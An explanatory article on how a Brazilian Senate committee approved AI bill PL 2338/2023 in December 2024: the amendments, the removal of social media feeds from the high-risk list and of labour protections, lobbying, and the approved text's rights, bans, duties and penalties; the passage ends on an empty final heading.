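# The Brazilian Senate AI committee's final report and approval of bill PL 2338/2023, December 2024

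## The committee, the bill and the version of 28 November 2024

On 5 December 2024 a temporary committee of Brazil's Senate approved a full replacement text for bill PL 2338/2023, a proposed general law on artificial intelligence. Industry groups and technology companies had resisted the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation. Unions and digital-rights groups wanted a law but objected to the concessions senators made to get one. The rapporteur had cut most of the protections for workers in November, and in the final week he removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems.

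### From the jurists' draft to the committee

Brazilian legislators had been filing AI bills since 2019, and the early ones were mostly short lists of principles. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, approved one of them, PL 21/2020, which has ten articles and leaves regulation to the technical bodies of each sector. In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists under the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva to draft a fuller text, and the commission finished its work that December.

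Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. According to *Parecer* (2024), Senator Eduardo Gomes's later report on the bill, Pacheco took much of the text from the jurists' draft. The bill's original 45 articles covered the rights of people affected by AI systems, categories of risk, companies' internal governance, civil liability, the reporting of serious incidents, and penalties.

On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created the Internal Temporary Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA in Portuguese) to examine this bill and the others on the same subject. A speaker at a later human rights hearing counted more than 20 such bills in the Senate alone, according to a Senate transcript. Senator Carlos Viana chaired the CTIA. Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, was vice-chair and ran most of its hearings. Gomes received the bill on 23 August. He belongs to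 the PL, a right-wing opposition party, and had been the Bolsonaro government's leader in Congress, so he was not an obvious author for a text that the left would largely defend.

### How the procedure works

The rapporteur is the senator who writes the committee's report on a bill. Other senators propose changes as numbered amendments, and the rapporteur recommends accepting, partially accepting or rejecting each one. If the changes affect the whole bill, the rapporteur writes a substitute text (*substitutivo*) to replace it. The rapporteur makes any later revisions to the report in a supplement (*complementação de voto*). Once the rapporteur has read the report aloud, senators may ask for time to study it, normally once and for at most five days.

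The committee then votes. A majority of its members must be present, and if most votes support the rapporteur's report, it becomes the committee's official opinion. In a symbolic vote, the chair asks those who agree to stay as they are, then declares the result without taking a roll call or recording individual positions.

Some Senate committees can pass a bill without a vote of the full Senate, in what is called a "terminative" decision. PL 2338 was "non-terminative", as Senado Federal's *Resultado da 23ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) confirms, so the CTIA could only recommend a text to the full Senate. If the Senate passed the bill, it would go to the Chamber, and return to the Senate if the deputies changed it. When colleagues asked for more time, Gomes repeatedly argued that the committee stage was only the first step.

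### The postponements of June and July 2024

Gomes presented a preliminary substitute text on 24 April 2024. Two weeks later ITS Rio, a technology-policy institute, sent him comments in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) and remarked on how little time it had been given. A formal report followed on 7 June and a new one on 18 June. Most senators engaged with the bill late. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill's procedural record, lists six amendments filed by the first report and 99 by the end of 18 June. That day two senators asked for time to study the text, and the committee agreed to hold more hearings, which took place on 1, 2 and 3 July.

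On 4 July Gomes read a supplement that moved some way towards industry's position. Regulators classifying a system as high-risk would now have to weigh the probability and severity of harm, and only "relevant" damage would count. But he rejected an amendment to drop "large scale" from the high-risk criteria, and he defended public participation in algorithmic impact assessments, the documented analyses of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records his argument that risk-based regulation needs some degree of public scrutiny. He also added a provision under which a council of regulators would work with the Labour Ministry to assess the effects of AI on the workforce.

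Viana set the vote for 9 July and then called it off at the start of the meeting. The transcript, Senado Federal's *21ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), records two complaints about the bill. Senator Izalci Lucas, holding a report from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), said the text regulated the technology itself instead of its uses and would drive start-ups' work to other countries. Senator Marcos Rogério was worried about online speech. He said he had gone through the text clause by clause and found that AI was the smaller part of it, and that much of the rest concerned networks and disinformation. Izalci thought the disinformation quarrel was a distraction and wanted it kept out of the bill.

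Viana answered the industry complaint by saying that the rapporteur had met nine of the confederation's ten points and that the tenth had become a public controversy. Gomes was openly annoyed about this, but he agreed to wait because bills that reached the Chamber without a prior understanding between the houses tended to stall. The postponement had no end date. Pacheco had asked that same morning for a vote before the recess of 18 July, but Viana thought one unlikely before October's municipal elections, according to Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024).

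### The version read on 28 November

The committee held one more hearing, in September, and then did nothing in public until late November, when Gomes presented a new supplement. He read it on 28 November in a 39-minute meeting. Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records his tally of the work: 470 days since the committee began, five extensions of its term, one preliminary text and four reports, 149 amendments, and more than 2,000 pages of outside contributions. He also spoke of dozens of hearings and experts, though the procedural record lists 14 hearings. He recommended 26 of the 149 amendments in full and 29 in part.

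The text kept the bill's basic design. It still prohibited a small group of excessive-risk systems, put extra duties on high-risk ones, and relied on existing sector regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD), instead of creating a new agency. The concessions changed how much AI the stricter rules would cover and how a company would find out that they applied to it.

The largest of these changes was to the preliminary assessment. Pacheco's original bill and the July text required a company to first assess its own system to determine its risk category. The November version made this a voluntary good practice, with incentives for companies that did it. Gomes credited the change in part to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli and described it as a move away from "mere regulatory compliance". The duties on high-risk systems were still mandatory, but a company that considered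 its system low-risk no longer had to document why, so a regulator who disagreed would have less information to start from.

Gomes also removed the "large scale" criterion, reversing his July decision and accepting Izalci's Amendment 104. He argued that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data, so the criterion could burden nearly all of them. This argument is strange because a model trained on a lot of data may serve only a few people. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who wanted stronger rules, described the criterion in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato as large-scale *implementation*, which is about how widely a system is used. Gomes himself had said earlier in the same speech only that classification would no longer rest on scale of use alone, which sounds as if the criterion would remain but carry less weight.

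A broad research exemption would cover the investigation, testing and development of AI systems before they reach the market or enter service, but not testing in real conditions. The law would also not apply to individuals who use AI for private, non-economic purposes. Both changes came from amendments by Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. Gomes also dropped the requirement for companies to designate a person in charge of AI governance, leaving them to organise that internally. He extended the simplified regimes, which carry lighter obligations, to public-interest projects and projects that serve industrial or science policy. Valente and Martins thought these categories were loose enough to let many systems escape the main duties.

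Industry did not get everything it wanted in the November text, which kept the regulators' power to add uses to the high-risk list. Some negotiators had wanted to limit the list to the uses named in the law. Valente and Martins, who disliked much of the rest of the text, considered this power essential to keep the law from becoming outdated soon after its approval.

### The labour provisions

Gomes removed most of the worker protection rules in Article 58 of the substitute text, including measures to reduce the risk of mass layoffs and a guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect workers. He also removed the provision on workers' part in algorithmic impact assessments. When he read the supplement, he mentioned only what he had added.

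Senado Federal's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* would have guaranteed human review when an automated system disciplines or dismisses someone. Its justification was that algorithms make mistakes and can carry over the biases in their data, as with a recruitment system that Amazon abandoned in 2018 after finding that it disadvantaged women. The provision on layoffs addressed a different danger, that a system can work as intended and still put many people out of work.

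According to Valente and Martins, CNI had pressed for the removal of the worker protections, in addition to complaining about innovation. They also reported that the government had been quietly supporting Gomes's text but began to favour a weaker one once the economic and industry ministries joined the negotiations. Both were campaigning for stricter regulation, and this is their interpretation of private talks, but it fits the sequence of texts. In July Gomes was still adding a labour provision, and by late November he was deleting most of an article.

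The unions were in an awkward position because the bill was still the only general AI law on offer. In a joint note, the national union confederations (Centrais Sindicais) supported the bill and its approval. The engineers' union SEESP was more critical. Its *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023* called the labour guarantees in the November report insufficient and objected that unions had no seats in the proposed regulatory system. The digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil also backed the November text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), but called the labour changes a setback. It pointed out that Brazil's constitution already promises workers protection "in the face of automation", a promise that the deleted rules would have helped put into practice.

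Only guidelines remained. The July text had already given the council of regulators the task of setting guidelines to mitigate potential risks to workers. In November Gomes added one on continuous training and professional development, drawing on amendments by Senators Fabiano Contarato, Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus. A dismissed worker can invoke a right to human review against an employer, but has nothing to claim under a guideline in favour of training programmes. Gomes answered that employment deserved its own laws, for which these guidelines would be a basis. In July he had teased Contarato, the author of several labour amendments, for trying to hold a constitutional convention inside a report on AI.

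The deletions caused no open conflict in the committee. Rogério Carvalho, a senator from the governing Workers' Party, compared the report to embroidery, congratulated Gomes on it and asked for a quick vote. Resistance came from outside the committee, mostly from groups that wanted looser rules. Brasil de Fato named CNI, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents as the vote approached. The software industry association ABES (2024), which represents more than 2,000 companies, most of them small, acknowledged on 2 December that the new version improved on July's but said problems remained.

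Viana set the timetable at the end of the meeting on 28 November. He ruled that senators could no longer ask for time to study the report, because Gomes had read a supplement and not a new report. They could still file amendments until Monday 2 December. The committee would vote on Tuesday 3 December, nominally at 11 a.m., after senators had dealt with the annual budget law. Gomes hoped the bill would reach the full Senate that same week.

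## The changes made between 28 November and 5 December

Senators filed 49 more amendments after Gomes read his November supplement, 47 of them on Monday 2 December, the last day Viana had allowed. Laércio Oliveira filed the first, Amendment 150, on 28 November and the last, Amendment 198, on 3 December. Gomes ruled on the last one even though it was a day late. Senado Federal's procedural record shows that Mecias de Jesus filed the most, with 19, followed by Efraim Filho with eight, Izalci Lucas with seven and Marcos Rogério with six. Most of these would have reduced companies' duties. Two Workers' Party senators, Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, each filed two amendments that would have increased them.

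### The supplement of 3 December and the 48-hour delay

Gomes answered within a day, filing a new supplement on Tuesday 3 December. The committee was due to vote that morning, but Viana postponed the meeting. Senators from both the government and the opposition had challenged two points in the report, Congresso em Foco reported, and Gomes agreed to give the two sides 48 hours to respond. Viana moved the vote to Thursday 5 December, ruled out further amendments and said the committee would vote with or without an agreement. Pacheco had already put the bill on the full Senate's agenda for the same day.

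Congresso em Foco did not name the two points. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) write that the new disputes that week were over copyright and information integrity, so these are the most likely candidates. "Information integrity" is the bill's term for an information environment that supplies reliable, diverse and accurate information and promotes freedom of expression.

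Gomes's lists of accepted and partly accepted amendments on 3 December and 5 December differ in only one entry. Amendment 157, by Marcos Rogério, is missing from the first and accepted in the second. This amendment, which reserves the regulation of online content for another law, seems to have been added during the 48-hour delay. The removal of platforms from the high-risk list came before the delay, because the three amendments behind it are already on the 3 December lists. A clerical slip is possible, since the same lists show Amendment 183 as both accepted and partly accepted. But the article that Gomes presented on 5 December follows the wording of Amendment 157 almost exactly, so there is no doubt about where it came from.

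### How platforms left the high-risk list

Under the November text, a system could become high-risk in two ways. The law listed certain uses, and regulators could add others under criteria in Article 15. They would do this through the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network of regulators that the ANPD would coordinate. In the final supplement, Gomes removed social media feeds from the list and narrowed the regulators' power to add to it.

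Gomes began with the list, from which he deleted one item. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the news outlet Núcleo, describes the item as covering systems for the curation, diffusion, recommendation and automated distribution of content. In practice, that meant the algorithms of companies such as YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta. Gomes credited the deletion to Amendments 153, 165 and 183, by Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of 5 December, records him explaining that the item was "excessively generic" and that its imprecision could harm important sectors and freedom of expression.

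Gomes also changed Article 15, which sets the criteria for adding high-risk uses. Drawing on another part of Amendment 153, he deleted the criterion covering risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. He did this in the name of free expression, which is odd because under the old wording a system that suppressed lawful speech could have become high-risk for that reason. A week earlier, he had told the committee that information integrity was inseparable from free expression.

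Gomes also deleted Article 31, on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code). As Zanatta and Rielli quote it, the article required developers to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before putting such a system on the market. These included risks to information integrity, free expression, fundamental rights in general and the environment. He gave the same free-expression reason for this deletion, which does not explain why he removed the environmental part. The bill kept other duties for generative systems.

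Amendment 157 then became Article 77. It allows only specific legislation to regulate how content circulates online where this could affect free expression, and it expressly covers the AI that platforms use to moderate and recommend posts. The other deletions removed grounds for regulating platforms under this bill. Article 77 goes further by limiting what regulators could later do on any ground.

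### One feed before and after

Under the text of 28 November, an AI system that chose which clips a video app showed each user was on the high-risk list. The company behind the app would have had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, be transparent about how it managed data and take measures against discriminatory bias. People affected by the system would have had rights to an explanation, to contest its output and to human review. If Congress had left feeds off the list, a regulator could still have tried to add them by arguing that they endangered the democratic process.

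Under the text of 5 December, the feed is no longer on the high-risk list, so the duties that come with high-risk status no longer apply to it. The company still owes its users the basic rights that apply at every level of risk, including the right to be told that an interaction is automated and protection against unlawful discrimination. It also may not build a system for a prohibited purpose, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to induce behaviour that harms them. If the same company uses AI to screen job applicants, that system remains high-risk, because the bill classifies uses rather than companies.

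A regulator who wanted to put the feed back on the list could no longer use the most obvious criterion, which was removed from Article 15, but could still weigh the probability and severity of harm to people or groups. The platform could then invoke Article 77, arguing that a regulator's decision is not specific legislation. It might also argue that a general AI law is not "specific" either, and so resist even the basic duties where they affect content ranking. The wording does not settle this, and a court probably would have to.

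### The dispute over free expression

Marcos Rogério based Amendment 157 on Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Brazil has incorporated into its law. His justification, published by Senado Federal, sets out a three-part test for restrictions on expression. Any restriction must be set out clearly in advance by law, serve a legitimate aim such as public order or the rights of others, and be necessary and proportionate. He concluded from the first condition that an administrative rule should not be able to restrict online speech, whether directly or through requirements on the AI that moderates and recommends content.

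This argument is strongest against the old Article 15. An agency that can decide which systems threaten "political pluralism" has a lot of discretion over the channels its government's critics use. The argument is weaker against the item on the high-risk list, because Congress itself would have enacted that item. The complaint there has to be that the wording was too vague, and Gomes could have answered it by tightening the text. Humberto Costa and Mecias de Jesus had filed amendments that would have kept or altered the item, but Gomes rejected them.

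High-risk status also does not require anything to be removed. Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders told Núcleo that information integrity was about making systems more reliable and should not be used to force platforms to moderate individual posts. But Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil who was on her side of the debate, told the same outlet that specialists had no uniform understanding of what information integrity meant. The lack of an agreed meaning is a problem in a law that companies have to follow.

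Reporters Without Borders blamed pressure from technology companies and far-right parties, and described the systems as excluded from the scope of the law. That overstates the effect of the deletion from the list, which changes the feed's risk category, but it is a more accurate description of Article 77. The organisation also pointed out that the matter now had to wait for possible future legislation. The obvious candidate was PL 2630/2020, known as the Fake News Bill, which would have given platforms new responsibilities. Congress had spent years on it, but the president of the Chamber declared it dead in 2024, according to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025). Reserving the subject for a specific law therefore left it without such a law, at least for some time.

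Zanatta and Rielli listed the changes under "possible setbacks" but still called for the Senate to pass the bill. They gave more weight to the fact that regulators had kept the power to add high-risk uses. They said this power had come under pressure, possibly with the federal government's support.

### What Gomes accepted and refused

Of the 49 late amendments, Gomes accepted four, partly accepted 14 and rejected 30, and Efraim Filho withdrew one. The table groups amendments that Gomes answered together. It counts Amendment 183 as accepted. It counts Amendment 165 as partly accepted, as Gomes listed it in the formal vote, although he called it accepted in his speech.

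| Amendments and authors | Subject | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (Laércio Oliveira) | Seats for employers' confederations in the SIA | Rejected | The SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent sectors |
| 151 (Marcos Rogério), 159 (Carlos Portinho), 162 (Mecias de Jesus), 185 and 187 (Izalci Lucas), 192 and 194 (Efraim Filho) | Copyright | Partly accepted | Balance between sectors without undue limits on copyright |
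| 191 (Efraim Filho) | Copyright, Art. 62 | Accepted | Same |
| 161, 168 and 178 (Mecias de Jesus), 193 (Efraim Filho) | Copyright | Rejected | None given separately |
| 152 (Marcos Rogério), 180 (Humberto Costa), 188 (Rogério Carvalho) | Labour provisions, including human supervision | Rejected | The text has minimum guarantees; the executive should develop the debate |
| 153 (Marcos Rogério), 165 (Mecias de Jesus) | Platforms off the high-risk list; 153 also covers Art. 15 | Partly accepted | Provision too generic; free expression |
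| 183 (Izalci Lucas) | Platforms off the high-risk list | Accepted | Same |
| 177 (Mecias de Jesus), 179 (Humberto Costa) | Keeping or altering the platform item | Rejected | Same |
| 189 (Rogério Carvalho) | High-risk status for large-scale content distribution on services open to minors | Rejected | Art. 13 already protects minors |
| 154 (Marcos Rogério) | Narrower reporting of serious incidents | Rejected | The passage concerns serious incidents and should stay |
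| 155 (Carlos Viana) | Free zones for AI data centres | Rejected | Could discourage Brazilian equipment makers |
| 156 (Carlos Portinho), 160 (Mecias de Jesus) | Division of powers between regulators | Partly accepted | Clarifies who acts where no sector regulator exists |
| 157 (Marcos Rogério) | Online content left to a specific law | Accepted | Avoids restrictive readings of free expression |
| 158 (Marcos Rogério) | Three-year review | Partly accepted | The SIA will study periodically whether the law needs updating |
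| 163 and 164 (Mecias de Jesus), 184 (Izalci Lucas), 198 (Laércio Oliveira) | Narrower duties for general-purpose and generative AI | Rejected | The text already ties the duties to systemic risk |
| 166 and 170 (Mecias de Jesus), 186 (Izalci Lucas) | Risk categories, including a closed high-risk list | Rejected | The list must stay open to new uses |
| 167 (Mecias de Jesus) | Regulators' discretion over impact assessments | Partly accepted | A system's life cycle becomes one of the limits |
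| 169 (Mecias de Jesus) | Extra condition for exercising rights over high-risk systems | Rejected | Existing conditions are balanced |
| 171 and 176 (Mecias de Jesus), 182 (Izalci Lucas), 195 (Efraim Filho) | Preliminary and impact assessments | Rejected | Earlier versions had already relaxed the rules |
| 172 (Mecias de Jesus) | Regulators' discretion to add high-risk uses | Partly accepted | Regulators must justify additions, for legal certainty |
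| 173 (Mecias de Jesus) | Penalties | Rejected | Similar to amendments already examined |
| 174 (Mecias de Jesus) | More exemptions from the law | Rejected | The research exemption is already broad |
| 175 (Mecias de Jesus), 181 (Izalci Lucas), 196 (Efraim Filho) | A change of purpose alone would not change a company's legal role | Rejected | A new purpose can change the level of risk |
| 190 (Efraim Filho) | Laws that still apply to exempt research | Accepted | Clarifies that they cover every listed activity |
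| 197 (Efraim Filho) | Not specified in the record | Withdrawn | – |

All four Workers' Party amendments failed. Gomes's reply to Amendment 189 is his least convincing. Rogério Carvalho had proposed a narrower version of the platform item, limited to services that minors can use or that affect their rights. Gomes replied that Article 13 already protected minors, pointing to its ban on systems made to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, but that is a different harm from a feed that pushes damaging content at teenagers.

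Gomes rejected both Marcos Rogério's request to remove the remaining protections for workers and the Workers' Party's request to strengthen human supervision. He gave the same reason for both decisions, that the text offered minimum guarantees.

Industry lost on some of the issues it cared about most. CNI and the technology companies wanted the high-risk list closed to additions. Gomes refused, partly because a fixed list would become outdated. He also argued that if regulators could not act on a risky use that Congress had failed to foresee, companies in that area would have an unfair advantage over those whose uses were already listed, and Brazilian industry could suffer. He made a concession through Amendment 172, which requires regulators to justify each addition.

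Gomes also kept the duties on general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, including ones their developers did not design them for. Four amendments would have narrowed these duties, but Gomes replied that the text already limited them to systems with systemic risk, those whose wide effects could seriously harm individual and social rights. He also rejected a proposal by Viana, the committee's chair, for free zones where data centres could import equipment without paying tax, objecting that this might hurt Brazilian manufacturers of the same equipment.

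Senators filed 198 amendments while the bill was in the committee. Gomes accepted 27, partly accepted 57 and rejected 110, and senators withdrew four. The number accepted at least in part rose from 55 on 28 November to 84 a week later. This increase overstates how much he conceded in the final week, because only 18 of the additional 29 were late amendments. The other 11 are the net result of Gomes reclassifying older ones, mostly, as he explained, to credit amendments he had already drawn on without mentioning them.

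### The evidence on lobbying

The Senate's procedural record documents some of the lobbying. CNI sent the Senate proposals for the bill in a letter dated 11 November 2024. A government-relations manager from Google Brasil spoke at the committee's hearing on 3 July, and the director of Conselho Digital, an association that Agência Pública describes as funded by major technology companies, spoke on 1 July. The development ministry confirmed to Núcleo that it had also received CNI's suggestions, and said the confederation had not obtained everything it asked for. This was ordinary advocacy, and artists and unions also wrote to the Senate and spoke at its hearings.

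Martins (2025), in *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump*, reports that a group including senators and the committee's vice-chair travelled to Washington in March 2024 and met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as US officials and think-tank representatives. After the trip, two of the senators filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some in identical language. The identical wording suggests a common source, which could be a company, a trade association or a shared adviser. Similarly, in the final week, Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho, from three different parties, each made the same technical request about changes in a system's purpose.

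Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, told a human rights hearing on the morning of 3 December that lobbying, mainly by big technology companies and industry, had caused setbacks in the bill. Senado Federal's *51ª Reunião da Comissão de Direitos Humanos e Legislação Participativa* (2024) shows that she was speaking of the 28 November version, so her testimony is not evidence about how platforms were removed from the list.

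The most serious claim comes from anonymous sources who worked in the Senate or followed the committee. They told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators. Núcleo's report does not tie the claim to any particular amendment, and nothing in the public record proves that a company wrote Amendment 153 or 157. Agência Pública's later investigation contains detailed anonymous accounts of pressure and bargaining, but they concern the Fake News Bill. For the AI bill, the investigation is more useful as a measure of the companies' lobbying capacity. It counted 75 government-relations staff at 15 large technology companies in Brazil, 19 of them at Meta, and found that two in three had previously worked in government. The count comes from LinkedIn profiles and leaves out trade associations, so the real number is probably higher.

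Núcleo requested the lists of visitors who attended the Senate's sessions from 3 to 5 December. The Senate's security department refused, citing an internal directive that treats visitors' names as protected personal data. The Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests.

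## What the approved text requires

The committee's substitute text, Amendment 199, classifies AI systems by use and imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses. Senado Federal's procedural record lists only one wording change after the committee stage, in Article 44, so the revised text that Senado Federal (2024) attached to the bill on 19 December is a good guide to what the committee approved.

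### Scope and exemptions

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers simple scoring tools as well as chatbots. Rogério Carvalho had wanted to limit the definition to models whose workings are too complex to analyse. Gomes refused in his supplement of 28 November, *Complementação de Voto*, because this could narrow the law's scope too much.

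The bill would bind developers, distributors and "appliers" (*aplicadores*). Appliers are companies, public bodies or individuals that use a system in their own name or for their own benefit. The bill calls all three groups "AI agents", which here does not mean autonomous software.

Article 1 exempts systems used only for national defence and services that only store and transport data for AI systems, in addition to the exemptions for private use and research that Gomes widened in November. Researchers must still obey consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law.

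### Rights of people affected by AI

Article 5 gives people some rights whatever the level of risk. They can find out that they are dealing with an automated system, through standard icons or symbols that are easy to recognise. They keep their rights under the data protection law, and they can demand that unlawful or abusive bias be corrected. This includes indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a group at a disadvantage.

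Article 6 gives people additional rights when a system is high-risk. They can challenge a decision, recommendation or prediction, ask for an explanation of it, and have a human review the decision. The explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time, but companies may withhold trade secrets. An earlier version gave people a broader right to human determination, which Gomes limited to high-risk systems in November.

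The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the art. Article 8 separately requires human supervision of high-risk systems, but waives it where supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the company adopts effective alternatives. A company that makes a million automated decisions a day could easily argue that supervising them would take disproportionate effort, so the scope of the waiver depends heavily on how strictly regulators interpret that term.

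### Prohibited uses

Article 13 prohibits systems meant to induce people to harm themselves or others, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to that end. It also prohibits systems that assess someone's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of committing a crime. Public authorities may not use general scores of people's social behaviour or personality to illegitimately or disproportionately restrict access to services or public policies.

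Zanatta and Rielli think the article would cover chatbots that imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and they cite the death of a 14-year-old in the United States. This is not certain, because most of the prohibitions depend on a system's purpose, and companion chatbots are not built to hurt their users. The clause on vulnerabilities is a better basis for such a case, since it covers a system's effect as well as its purpose.

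Purpose also matters in the prohibition on child sexual abuse material. Gomes's summary on 5 December refers to systems whose purpose is to produce such material. In November he had described a ban on any system that made it possible to produce it, whatever the company's intention. Taken literally, that could have outlawed ordinary image generators that some people misuse.

The article also bans autonomous weapons, which Article 4 defines as systems that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. But the exemption for national defence seems to exclude the armed forces' weapons from the law entirely, so the ban would apply mainly to the police and private security.

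Real-time remote biometric identification in public places, in practice mostly live facial recognition, is also on the prohibited list. Mecias de Jesus had tried to delete this item. Gomes refused, pointing out that these systems make errors, particularly against groups that are already marginalised. The text nevertheless allows live identification in four situations:

- in a criminal investigation or prosecution, if a judge has authorised it in advance, there is reasonable evidence that the person took part, no other means would produce the evidence and the offence is not a minor one
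- to find victims of crime or missing people, or to respond to a serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety
- when police catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge
- to recapture escaped defendants, carry out arrest warrants and enforce restrictions that a court has imposed

The exception for arrest warrants could be the widest. A camera has to scan every passer-by to find one wanted person, and a large city always has outstanding warrants, so the police could argue for scanning all the time. But the text requires the use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public authority must review what the algorithm infers. Data Privacy Brasil opposed these systems throughout 2024.

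### The high-risk list

With social media feeds gone, Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, which Zanatta and Rielli set out as follows.

| Area | High-risk use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety and operation of traffic control, water and electricity networks | The system must be decisive and pose a significant risk to physical safety or essential services |
| Education | Selecting, assessing or monitoring students | For selection, the system must be a determining factor; monitoring only for safety does not count |
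| Employment | Recruitment, screening, promotion, dismissal and evaluation of workers | – |
| Essential services | Deciding who gets or loses public and private services, including welfare | – |
| Emergencies | Setting priorities among calls to services such as fire and medical assistance | – |
| Courts | Helping judges establish facts or apply the law | Needs a risk to individual freedoms or democratic governance; administrative work does not count |
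| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles in public areas | Significant risk to physical safety |
| Health | Assisting diagnosis and medical procedures | Significant risk to physical and mental health |
| Policing | Searching large datasets for patterns and behavioural profiles | – |
| Administrative investigations | Assessing the credibility of evidence, or predicting offences from individual profiles | – |
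| Biometrics | Recognising emotions | Confirming a specific person's identity does not count |
| Borders | Assessing whether to admit people to the country | – |

Article 13 bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate the risk of crimes, infractions or reoffending. One entry in Article 14 is hard to reconcile with this ban, because it treats predicting offences from individual profiles as only high-risk when an administrative authority does it. Regulators or courts would have to decide which article applies to which systems.

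Regulators can add uses under Article 15 if the probability and severity of harm justify it. Article 16 requires them to consult the public, analyse the regulatory impact and, since the final week's changes, give reasons. The preliminary assessment is voluntary, but a sector regulator can ask a company to do one, and it can count in the company's favour if a regulator later considers penalties. The coordinating authority can also reclassify a system after hearing from the company.

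Companies may still struggle to predict whether their systems will count as high-risk. Empresas & Negócios (2026) points to Europe, which uses risk categories similar to those in the Brazilian bill. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, but in surveys 33% of start-ups expected their own products to be. Some of those start-ups were probably wrong about the law, but fear of regulation can discourage investment even when it is mistaken.

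### Duties and penalties

Article 25 requires a company to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. The company can choose its own method, but it must at least examine the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures against harm and how well those measures work. Developers and appliers share this duty according to their roles and can ask each other for information. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets. In July Gomes defended public participation in these assessments, but by November he had postponed it until after they were finished.

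Articles 29 and 30 deal with general-purpose and generative AI. If such a system poses systemic risk, its developer must provide technical documentation and clear instructions so companies building on the system understand how it works. Generative systems must also attach an identifier to synthetic content, as far as the technology allows, so people can check its origin.

The software association ABES objected that these articles treated all generative AI as inherently dangerous. Gomes replied that the duties apply only where there is systemic risk, but the definition in Article 4 is loose enough to cover almost any popular model. ABES wanted a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, as in the US executive order of the time. Companies could easily check whether they had crossed it, but computing power is a poor measure of harm.

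Article 42 requires AI agents to report serious incidents. Gomes kept the article's reference to information integrity and free expression, so even a social media feed that is not high-risk could in principle cause a reportable incident. According to a compliance summary by Moklabs (2026), companies that discover unexpected relevant risks after release must also inform the authorities and the people affected.

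The bill has different civil liability regimes, according to *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024), a summary by the law firm Dannemann. Consumers would sue under the Consumer Defence Code and most other people under the Civil Code. If the way a system works makes it excessively hard for victims to prove their case, the judge must shift the burden of proof to the other side.

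Article 50 penalties include warnings, publicizing the infringement, fines, and restricting or suspending a system. The maximum fine is R$50 million per infringement, and Moklabs also gives a limit for companies of 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil. If the lower of the two limits applies, as in Brazil's data protection law, a group with R$500 million in Brazilian revenue would face a fine of at most R$10 million per infringement. The R$50 million limit would apply only to groups earning more than R$2.5 billion in Brazil. An amendment by Mecias de Jesus, published by Senado Federal, would have prevented regulators from imposing several penalties for the same conduct, but Gomes rejected proposals of this kind.

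### Who would enforce the law

Brazil already has regulators for telecommunications (Anatel), health products (Anvisa), aviation (Anac), electricity (Aneel) and banking (the central bank). Under the SIA, each would apply the AI law in its own sector. As coordinator, the ANPD would issue general rules and represent Brazil in international AI bodies, but it would not rank above the other regulators. It would regulate directly only where an activity has no sector regulator. Gomes reworded Article 47 in the final week to make this limit explicit. Palma (2025) calls the ANPD's direct regulatory role residual in a legal opinion, *Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA*.

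A council of regulators, CRIA, would produce guidelines and help its members cooperate, and a committee of scientists and other specialists, CECIA, would give technical guidance. Regulators could also authorise sandboxes, in which companies test innovative systems for a limited time under relaxed rules. Small firms, start-ups and research institutions would get priority access.

Article 78 requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. The SIA's opinions are only advisory, so Congress would still have to pass any amendment. Gomes used the clause to postpone regulating "interactive AI", a subject Senator Nelsinho Trad had raised in an amendment.

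### A rejected job applicant

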